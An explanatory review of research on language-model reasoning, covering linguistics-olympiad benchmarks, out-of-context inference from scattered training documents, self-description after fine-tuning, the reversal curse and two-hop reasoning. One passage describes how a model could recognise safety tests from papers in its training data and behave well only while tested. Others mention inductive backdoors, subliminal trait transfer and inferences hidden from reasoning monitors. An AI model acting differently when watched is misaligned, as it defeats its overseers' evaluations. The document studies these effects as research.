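Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered scores by about 1.6 points. Sánchez and colleagues say the reasoning used up the 30 minutes allowed and made the final answers harder to extract. The drop reflects the time limit more than the effect of reasoning itself. Without the limit, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 scored 26.7 with its reasoning mode on and 19.4 with it off.

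### Where automatic scores misled

The automatic scores ranked the five jury-graded systems in the right order but were much too high for the three weakest. The jury gave the two strongest models about four points more than the software did, and gave the other three 12 to 14 points fewer.

Partial credit is one cause, as an example from another benchmark shows. The word for "iguana" in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, is *kahma*, and "your iguana", said to several people, is *kahmanama*, with *-mana-* inserted into the middle of the noun. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. Most of the letters match, but the model added a wrong ending and so missed the rule being tested. Similarly, the best-of-four answers for Iquito had a chrF of 83.5, but only 25% matched exactly, and the jury gave them 4.5 points out of 20.

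The software also did not score explanations, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones. Jurors give points for a correct rule written out in prose, even if the final answer contains a mistake. For Komnzo, the jury gave Claude 16 points out of 20, while the software gave it the equivalent of 9.2.

The explanations showed the jurors how the models had reached their answers. Students tended to find one compact analysis for a whole problem, while models often worked question by question and sometimes contradicted themselves. In several answers, Gemini wrongly explained how Yélî Dnye forms certain words, then gave the correct explanation when asked about it directly. Some of this inconsistency probably arose because the organisers asked for a separate explanation with each task. But the strongest models also missed some broad patterns that students had found. No model identified the Komnzo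 element *-a-*, which marks events in the less recent past.

### Separating reasoning from prior knowledge

A model can't have memorised the answers to a new problem, but it might already know something about the language. Sánchez and colleagues tested for this with multiple-choice questions on the five languages, such as where people speak them and which of four strings is a real word. Nine models scored between 55% and 83%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But Claude Opus 4.8, which did best on the puzzles, came seventh on these questions. Knowledge scores correlated weakly with puzzle scores (0.38), and with only nine models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

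They also removed the languages' names and background details from the problems. Most of the seven models they tried then scored lower, but the changes could have been due to chance. The clearest effect was a 5.8-point drop on Yélî Dnye, partly because the language's name contains a clue. *Dnye* means "language", and one question asked for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

Researchers often check published puzzles by asking a model the questions without the puzzle's data. A model that still answers correctly must be guessing or using what it already knows. Choudhary and colleagues used this check on two collections and, after reading GPT-4o's answers, removed 7 of 48 puzzles from one and 22 of 45 from the other. But this check can miss partial knowledge of a language, as can the Kalamang scores without the book.

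Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *LINGOLY-TOO* by changing the spelling. They took 82 UK olympiad puzzles and created up to six versions of each, replacing letters throughout while keeping the patterns that a solver needs. Marmonier and colleagues disguised French and Latin in a similar way, but for *LINGOLY-TOO* experts had to write separate rules for each puzzle.

In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and has two other forms for the remaining vowels. Scrambling the vowels at random would destroy this pattern, but exchanging the pair *e* and *i* for the pair *o* and *u* keeps it, so *ev* ("house") and *evsiz* ("homeless") could become *op* and *opsuz*. Someone who knows Turkish would probably not recognise the new words.

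The best models scored around 0.59 on the original puzzles, and GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, at 0.48. Without the puzzle data, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the originals and 0.02 on the respelled versions. Its correct answers included a Welsh translation of "A doctor went to Wales".

The drop from 0.59 to 0.48 probably overstates how much the models relied on prior knowledge, because strange spelling makes a puzzle harder for people too. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled version of one of six fairly easy puzzles, and scores were 5.7% lower on the respelled ones. The reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8% on the same six puzzles. But unfamiliar spelling can't explain the results for widely spoken languages, since average scores fell by 57 to 59 percentage points on the puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian.

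The researchers also tested the models on five UK puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online, and scores fell by a similar amount. The models could not have memorised these puzzles, so scores must have fallen because the models could no longer use what they knew about the languages, because the spelling was unfamiliar, or both.

LINGOLY-TOO also reports a measure that takes a model's worst score on any version of each puzzle. GPT-5 gets only 0.29 on this measure, which the paper presents as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. Brittle reasoning may explain part of the low score, but the lowest of seven scores will be below the average even for a solver whose mistakes are random. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and LINGOLY-TOO's published scores don't include Claude Opus 4.8 or its contemporaries.

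### Puzzles as a measure of data efficiency

The olympiad results show that a strong model can work out part of a grammar from very little text. They don't show how much ordinary text a model would need to learn a language, because puzzle designers choose their examples to be informative.

In the invented puzzle, only sentence 5 shows that *-sa* comes before *-lo*, because it is the only one with both a plural subject and a past-tense verb. A quarter of the 144 possible sentences have both. If five were picked at random, there would be a 23% chance that none of them did, and the solver would have to guess the order. They might also leave out one of the nouns or verbs. Ordinary text is even less convenient, because many sentences in a small sample contain words that appear nowhere else in it.

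Models find it harder to work out a language when they have few examples to learn from. Choudhary and colleagues labelled the grammatical features in 64 puzzles and noted which ones had barely enough examples to work out. The ten models they tested, up to GPT-4o, scored lower on puzzles with more of these features. They also did worse when words had more complex internal structure. In a puzzle in Bangime, a language of Mali, most of the models needed only five example sentences to answer every question except the one that involved an ending that marks grammatical person. In a puzzle in Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language with long verb endings, none of them solved more than one question. Marking the boundaries between the parts of words helped the better models.

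A puzzle also tests only words that a solver can work out from its data, while the Kalamang test includes some words that a solver can't work out from the grammar book. A model could therefore win a gold medal at the olympiad and still be unable to translate a page of text in any of the five languages.

Solvers also have the advantage of knowing that the puzzle has a solution. They can safely treat *hepisalo* as a regular verb, because a fair designer would not use an exception as the only example of a rule. A linguist who hears *hepisalo* once in a village has no such guarantee and would need to hear several more verbs before trusting the pattern.

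## Inferring unstated facts from scattered training documents

The model that identified City 50337 as Paris had to answer without any of its training documents in the prompt, whereas a contestant in a linguistics olympiad has all the example sentences on one page and can reread them at any time.

This requires out-of-context reasoning, as does the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. Evans notes that this reasoning may happen inside the network as it answers, or partly during training.

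In the deductive form, training documents state the premises and the model has to combine them. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) train models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then ask about a < c. In the inductive form, no document states such a premise, and the model has to find the pattern behind many separate observations. The city experiment is inductive, but it grew out of earlier work on the deductive form.

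### A chatbot that answers in German

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) discusses how a model could undermine safety tests. A model's training data may include papers that describe how developers test models. A model that connected those papers to its own situation could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. To do this, it would have to use papers that the prompt never mentions.

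To test a simple version of this ability, they invented seven chatbots and described each in a sentence. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the descriptions, then gave it only a chatbot's name and a question, and asked it to reply as that chatbot. To reply correctly as Pangolin, it had to answer in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

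When the training data contained 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Paraphrasing a tenth of the copies was enough to beat the untrained model. The paraphrases added almost no information, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the low score with identical copies. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

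In a harder version of the test, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot. One set of documents said that Latent AI makes Pangolin and another said that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to combine the two facts. The best model scored only 9% on average. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the two facts.

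Berglund and colleagues also showed that a description could change what a model learned later. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on the chatbot descriptions, and trained a matched control without the descriptions of Pangolin. The two models' fine-tuning data differed by less than 10%. Both models then wrote film reviews as Pangolin during reinforcement learning. A positive review scored up to one point, and any reply in German scored ten more. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. The control never discovered the extra points and levelled off at an average reward of 0.94. After 500 training steps, the other model was answering in German 88% of the time, for an average reward of 9.16.

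Another experiment required something close to induction. Two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also contained an unattributed description that agreed with one of the sources. When TechNews matched the unattributed description for 75% of the 40, the model gave TechNews's description for 92% of the other 20. When the two sources matched equally often, it gave TechNews's description 60% of the time. No document stated which source was more reliable, so the model had to infer this from how often each one matched the unattributed descriptions.

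### Hiding a city in a list of distances

*Connecting the Dots* studied induction directly and gave it a formal definition. The latent fact is z. A function φ_T uses z to produce the training documents, and a second function φ_E uses it to produce the test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

The model sees the documents only during fine-tuning and the questions only afterwards. Because the questions take a different form from the documents, being good at the training task isn't enough to answer them, and the model must have learned the unstated fact z.

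For City 50337, z is Paris. In one document produced by φ_T, the city is 11,800 km from Santiago, and in another it is north of Kinshasa. One question produced by φ_E is which country the city is in. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, rounded the result to the nearest hundred and converted about half of the distances to miles. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that a nearby city would not reveal its location.

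A model might say "Paris" because Paris is a common answer to questions about cities. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an untrained one would not reveal this, because the untrained model usually refuses to identify a city it has no information about. The researchers therefore added a second baseline, which measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the same answer when asked about the other hidden cities. A model that always said "Paris" would do no better than this baseline.

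The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time on average, over ten training runs with different labels. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The set-up helped the model. Every training document and question came with an instruction saying that the model worked for a GPS company that gives cities coded names. The model therefore did not have to infer from the distances that "City 50337" stood for a real city.

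The researchers also chose famous cities because the models strongly favoured well-known places. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The model seems to have used the distances to find the region and prior knowledge to pick the most famous city there. A model would not have this advantage when recovering an obscure fact that developers had deleted, and its prior knowledge might lead it to a better-known alternative.

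It is also unclear how thoroughly the models had learned that the label meant Paris. Their typical error was 283 km on distances to faraway cities that were not in the training data, but they did worse on cities within 2,000 km. A person who knew that City 50337 was Paris would find the distance to Brussels easier to estimate than the distance to Santiago. The researchers attribute this to the models having trouble producing distances shorter than any they had trained on. This is plausible, and it means that a fine-tuned model can name the hidden city and still not use that knowledge to answer a closely related question.

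### Functions, coins and hidden bits

The other four tasks involved different kinds of latent facts. In the functions task, the researchers gave 19 simple functions meaningless six-letter names. Each basic training document was a short program that applied one function to a number, followed by the result, which might be 6 for an input of 19. They then asked the model to define the function in Python, although it had seen no definitions of these functions during fine-tuning.

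GPT-3.5 could do this for most of the simple functions. It correctly defined "subtract 1" about 65% of the time, but it often defined "add 5" as "add 1", "add 2" or "add 3". It had apparently learned that the function added a small number but couldn't say which one. In a separate run, though, it could define functions with much larger constants, such as "add 883". It struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. It could work backwards from an output to an input, but it was only slightly better than the baseline at feeding one function's output into another, even after training on this task with other functions.

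In the coin task, each document contained the result of one flip. The researchers trained some models on a coin that landed heads 70% of the time and others on one that landed heads 80% of the time, then asked which figure was right. All the models gave 80% as their most likely answer, but those trained on the 80% coin gave it a higher probability. The researchers could use this probability to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, so the models had learned something about the difference that their most likely answer did not show.

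The errors may have come partly from the models learning exaggerated biases. After training on the 70% coin, they predicted heads about 82% of the time, and after training on the 80% coin, about 97%. So for models trained on the 70% coin, "80%" was close to the bias they had learned. The researchers rescored the answers against the learned biases to see whether this explained the errors, but the results were inconclusive.

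The parity task had eight hidden bits, each 0 or 1. Each training document showed whether the sum of four to six of them was even or odd. When asked directly for the value of one bit, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80%. It could also use the bits in new ways, such as dividing one by three or choosing which of two words to print. The sums contained no errors, so Gaussian elimination can solve this version of the problem almost instantly.

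Models did worst on mixtures of functions. Each training document gave three input-output pairs from one of two hidden, unnamed functions. The model then had to pick the two functions from a list of five. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but still did poorly, even though it had learned to predict the training documents almost perfectly.

The researchers included the mixture task because, in the other tasks, a name such as "City 50337" might give the model somewhere to store what it learns. The poor result is consistent with that, although the task was also harder in other ways. Hints about a deleted fact in ordinary text would rarely all carry the same label, so the mixture task is probably the most realistic of the five in this respect.

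### How much more data the models used

All five tasks used far more data than an ideal reasoner would need:

| Latent fact | Training examples | Enough for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| One city | 5,045 | A few dozen |
| One function | About 2,500 | 2 or 3 |
| Bias of one coin | 1,500 | 122 |
| Eight hidden bits | 32,000 | 8 |
| Two functions in a mixture | 6,000 | About 5 |

The minimum data needed to identify a function applies only if the reasoner expects a simple one. If 19 becomes 6, the function could divide by three and round down, or it could subtract 13. If 30 also becomes 10, subtraction is ruled out. In the mixture task, the three pairs in one document are normally enough to identify the function behind them, so the reasoner only needs to see a document from each of the two functions. Five documents include both functions about 94% of the time.

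The models used about 12 times the minimum for the coin and 4,000 times the minimum for the hidden bits. But the researchers say they did not try to use as little data as possible, so these ratios don't show how much the models needed. The models might have identified the city from a tenth of the documents.

The models also received less separate evidence than the number of examples suggests. For each hidden city, the researchers chose 500 known cities, asked about both distance and direction, and worded every question in five ways. This produced 5,000 documents, and comparisons among the hidden cities account for the other 45. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from rewording, but GPT-3 could act on the chatbot descriptions only when its training data included rewordings of them. Models that learn by gradually adjusting their weights may therefore need some of this repetition.

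The researchers replicated the experiment with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, training it on 384,000 parity examples, 12 times as many as they had used for GPT-3.5. Both sizes of the model beat the baseline, but the 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the hidden bits than the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Why the same data in a prompt worked less well

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did worse on all five tasks than after fine-tuning. For cities, coins and hidden bits it did essentially no better than the baseline, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little difference. An ideal reasoner would need far fewer than 200 documents to identify the city or the hidden bits, so a shortage of evidence can't explain those two results.

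The comparison favored fine-tuning over prompting, and the researchers don't present it as a fair test. They chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, made no effort to find prompts that worked well, and did not let the model write out any reasoning. A person who had to name a city immediately after reading 200 distances, with no chance to draw a map, would probably fail too. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did better on the city task when given the documents in its prompt, though still worse than the fine-tuned models. A current model that could reason at length or run code would probably find most of the five tasks easy with the documents in its prompt.

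The comparison is more useful as evidence of when the inference took place. The fine-tuned model more likely linked the label to Paris during training than memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked. If GPT-3.5 could not work out the city from 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from documents it first had to recall. If the link did form during training, a developer who monitored the model's reasoning as it answered would not see the inference, because the model had already learned the answer.

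### Does the ability grow with the model?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They left out the functions task because of the cost. On the cities task, GPT-4 also learned the training data better, with a typical error of about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the coins, hidden bits and mixtures tasks, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered more questions about the latent facts correctly. For example, only GPT-4 could tell a biased coin from a fair one.

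This suggests that a stronger model learns more from the same documents, but the comparison covers only two models, and OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them. GPT-4 was also no better than GPT-3.5 at choosing between the 70% and 80% coins.

No one seems to have published a repeat of these five tasks on the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers can fine-tune those models only if the developer allows it, and much of the later work uses smaller open models. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that current models would do better still, but it gives little idea of how much better.

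### Models that describe their own habits

An unstated fact can also be about the model itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. According to Evans, the model then called itself "risk-loving". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another example from the same work, in which a model trained on insecure programs stated, "The code I write is insecure." Each training example showed a single choice or program, so these descriptions applied to a pattern across the examples.

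The models may have described their own behaviour accurately without examining it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The smallest possible addition was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity reproduced almost the whole effect. A single vector that favours risk, for example, could make a model both choose risky options and talk about risk, which would make its self-description accurate. The researchers also found that the effect was specific to each type of task, with no general self-awareness behind it.

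Later studies have checked how far such descriptions go beyond the training data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) separates narrow reports, which paraphrase particular examples, from broad ones, which describe a general habit. For a model trained on obvious lies, a narrow report would be that it can say the moon is made of cheese. The method also produced broad reports, such as "I tend to say things that are not true." This is closer to what we would expect from induction, and it was accurate, because the narrow training had made the models misbehave more generally.

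*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested whether models could explain habits that they could only have picked up in fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model to explain its answers to one set of questions. They also trained it to answer nonsense questions with invented vocabulary, but gave it no explanations for those. The model's explanations matched its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and on similar questions it had not trained on 79.8% of the time. A model that had never seen the nonsense questions explained this behaviour no better than chance, so general knowledge of how language models behave was not enough.

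*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour made their predictions more accurate, but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. On a test of discrimination, some of the improvement came from the models becoming more typical, so that a description of the average model fitted them better. The models did not consistently get better at predicting their own capabilities or their tendency to flatter users. An accurate self-description is therefore weak evidence of inference unless it fits the model better than it fits other models. The city experiment guarded against the same problem by checking whether the model also gave "Paris" as its answer for the other hidden cities.

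### Working back from behaviour to a name

In the Pangolin experiment, a model was given a chatbot's name and had to produce its behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the reverse, whether a model could identify the chatbot from its behaviour. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it rained or, if the day was dry, that a sprinkler was on. In this experiment, the observation was a set of replies in German, and the best explanation was that Pangolin had written them.

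Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. They kept Pangolin, changed Albatross so that it gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched one of these descriptions, and asked it for its name and how it behaves.

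GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without seeing any replies. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl less than 1% of the time. The 84% is less impressive given the 49% baseline, because the increase corresponds to only about two and a half bits of evidence. A reasoner who had to choose among the three chatbots would be almost certain after a single German reply.

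GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots by name. Replies full of words beginning with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Imran and colleagues suggest that the names Axolotl and Albatross may be harder to produce because they have more tokens, but they point out that this would not explain why GPT-4o was also worse at describing those two chatbots' behaviour.

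In a second experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels, in seven rounds of 50 replies each. A model that had already trained on the descriptions of Axolotl was using such words half the time after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions needed all seven. The descriptions therefore reduced the number of examples needed from about 350 to 200, which is an unusually direct sign that facts learned earlier can reduce the data needed later. GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit.

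It is less clear that the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, but its behaviour changed sharply only in the fourth, when it was already using the name less. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting the earlier training. The model may instead have learned faster because the descriptions had made the idea of choosing words by their first letter more familiar.

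### Old bird names and sports teams

The city and coin datasets each implied one intended answer, but training data can also suggest things that nobody meant to teach. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century bird names. The model then acted as if it were from the 19th century in general, according to Terry's (2026) summary of the result in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*.

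The inference is reasonable in one way, since most texts that use obsolete bird names are old. A model that has learned to predict such texts might well treat the names as a sign of when the author was writing. But the training data were equally consistent with a modern writer who used old names only for birds. The model's prior knowledge led it to the broader conclusion.

Terry tested whether a similar effect would appear with sports and politics. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to name favourite sports teams. One copy trained on 99 examples with teams from the American South, and the other on 98 with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. He asked both copies and the original model for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions he had chosen in advance.

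Both fine-tuned models changed in much the same way, without a clear political direction. They expressed more support for gun rights and abortion than the original model did. The original had almost always given gay marriage 9 out of 9, but both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it 1. When asked to explain a rating of 1, the southern model sometimes defended it and sometimes said it should have been a 9. The coastal model was less coherent overall and explained one rating of abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

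Both the southern and coastal models became more supportive of gun rights, so the teams could not be the reason. If Terry had trained only the southern model, the change could have looked like an inference from southern sports teams to southern politics. Terry suggests that training on strong preferences may have taught both models to express opinions, which the original model usually avoided, or that fine-tuning may have made their answers noisier. The test was small, with one training run for each set of teams. A favourite team is weak evidence of a person's politics, so even an ideal reasoner might have changed its answers only slightly.

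*Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) argues, from experiments on five language models, that the sound and unsound conclusions models draw after fine-tuning have the same cause, a tendency to associate concepts that occur together whether or not they are related. If this is right, a model that can recover a deleted fact from hints will also infer some false claims. A developer who already knows the deleted fact can check whether the model has recovered it, but someone who relies on the model to supply the fact can't tell from the answer alone whether it is sound.

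### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a human reader could see no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with a strong liking for cats generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of that model's weights rather than evidence that any reader could use. It also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights of the open models they tested, and that it depended on the size of the LoRA addition and on the instructions in the prompt. In one test, a liking for wolves showed up in 50.4% of the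 student's answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

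## When models fail to combine facts learned in training, and why

A model that can identify Paris from thousands of distances may still fail at inferences that look much simpler. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a language model often can't do this if its training data stated the fact in only one order.

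### Facts that work in one direction

The researchers invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The description always came before the name for 30 of the celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, because paraphrases had helped in the earlier experiment with Pangolin and the other chatbots. The training data also gave some facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated either way.

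When a question followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description, which is harder to reproduce word for word, 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0% for names and 0.1% for descriptions. The model didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. In the coin experiment, the probabilities had shown some learning that didn't appear in the models' top answers, but here they showed none. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset more than ten times the size made no difference.

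The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the 1,000 celebrities tested, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. However, Meta's first Llama models, which weren't trained to withhold such information, showed the same pattern.

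One cause is that training a model on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" adjusts its weights to make the name more likely after the description, without making the description more likely after the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. On one version of the task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

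More ordinary text would not necessarily fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

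*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) later reported much the same result with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was given a description from the same dataset and had to choose among four names. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question was. When it had the whole dataset in its prompt instead, it got nearly every answer right.

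### Two facts that never appear together

The reversal curse concerns a single fact, but in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether a model could combine two facts. For example, one training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All the people and cities were invented, so the model could not have learned the answer in pretraining.

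The researchers made 693 such sets of facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, to teach the model what the task required. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. Each item was written in 30 different ways, for a total of 68,580 questions and answers. The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on combined questions about the 243 sets.

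All four models had learned the separate facts and did well on questions that combined them when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure probabilities, the correct answers were about as improbable as answers taken from other questions.

Chain of thought helps because it breaks the question into two that the model can already answer. Once the model writes that Russ is married to Hay, the name "Hay" is in its context and can help it recall the second fact. Chain of thought probably helps much less with the reversal curse. A model that can't name Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* has no useful intermediate step to write down, though it could try listing composers and checking what it knows about each.

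Balesni and colleagues tried to remove the need for written reasoning. A language model processes text through a series of layers, in one direction. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. But if this were the only problem, facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. The researchers forced Llama to store marriages in earlier layers than birthplaces, and it still failed. Training it to represent the spouse's name internally while it read the question didn't help either. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

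Llama did answer some combined questions correctly without written reasoning when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in its prompt. However, *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that even with both facts in the prompt, models tend to guess at random if the prompt also contains distracting statements.

The most informative exception paired an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out its reasoning, it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. It could rarely answer these without recalling the real fact, so it combined the two in about a third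 of the cases where it could recall both.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in the linking item. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when trained on Russ's marriage, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when trained on Hay's birthplace. To join the two facts internally, it has to use the output form as if it were the input form, which it may never have learned to do. Pretraining would have given it plenty of practice with Scala in both roles, which would explain the better result with real facts, although the researchers regard that result as surprising and unexplained.

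City 50337 fits the same pattern, because the model already knew about Paris and only the label was new. A fact that developers have deleted might instead link two things that both appear only in the remaining hints, which would make it more like the Russ and Hay case.

The newest models in these fine-tuning experiments are from the GPT-4o generation, so the results are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Balesni and colleagues found signs that, on questions about real people and places, the gap in accuracy between answering with and without written reasoning shrinks as models get larger. Those results are hard to interpret because larger models may have memorised more of the answers instead of combining facts to reach them.

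### One direction inside the network

Several of the successful inferences have a simple explanation based on how fine-tuning changes a model. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers can influence a model by adding a fixed vector to these numbers as it runs, which is called steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning can amount to little more than adding such a vector.

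They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the hidden cities and functions and on the risky or safe choices from *Tell me about yourself*, using LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights. Adding LoRA to one layer worked at least as well as adding it to all of them. For cities and functions, the model with LoRA in every layer almost entirely failed to make the inference, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely.

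The researchers then compared the vectors that the single-layer LoRA added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the LoRA had learned to push the model in nearly the same direction, or its opposite, regardless of the text.

To check whether this push was enough to produce the effect, they extracted its direction and added it to the original model. This reproduced part of the effect, though less reliably. A single vector trained from scratch, without LoRA, did as well as LoRA or better. For the cities and functions, they added this vector only where the codename appeared.

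Wang and colleagues could also partly interpret the vector for the model trained on safe choices. The words it made most likely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in several other languages, but also "clarinet". The researchers propose that the model already has an internal representation of caution, which it uses for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushes the model towards this representation, changing both its choices and its description of itself.

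If this is right, fine-tuning of this kind can attach a new label only to a concept the model already has. A model that had never learned about Paris would have no representation of Paris for the vector to reach. At best, the vector might reach something more general, such as "a large city in western Europe".

However, some results don't fit the idea that the model already has one direction for each concept. For the cities and functions, the researchers estimated this direction by subtracting the model's activity for the codename from its activity for the real name. The trained vectors pointed in a very different direction, varied between training runs, and didn't correspond to any recognisable words. Several directions may have the same effect, or the vectors may work in some way that the explanation doesn't capture.

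### Knowledge that a model can recite but not use

A model can also know something and still be unable to build on it, as Mehri and Schütze (2026) show in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts that models already knew, such as which continent each place is on, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. For example, if Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the training data might state that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab. The models never saw the rule linking continents to animals. They then tested whether models trained on some places would give the right animal for others, such as "crab" for Munich.

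To do this, a model has to detect that the places with crabs are all in Europe. Mehri and Schütze tested this on 70 kinds of fact and eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the original answer from the model's internal activity. The classifier only added up weighted numbers, so it could succeed only if the model represented the distinction simply.

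This measure predicted which new labels a model would extend correctly, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong animal, it tended to choose one that the classifier had also ranked highly. The study didn't change how models represent facts, so it can't prove that the representation affects whether a model extends a label correctly.

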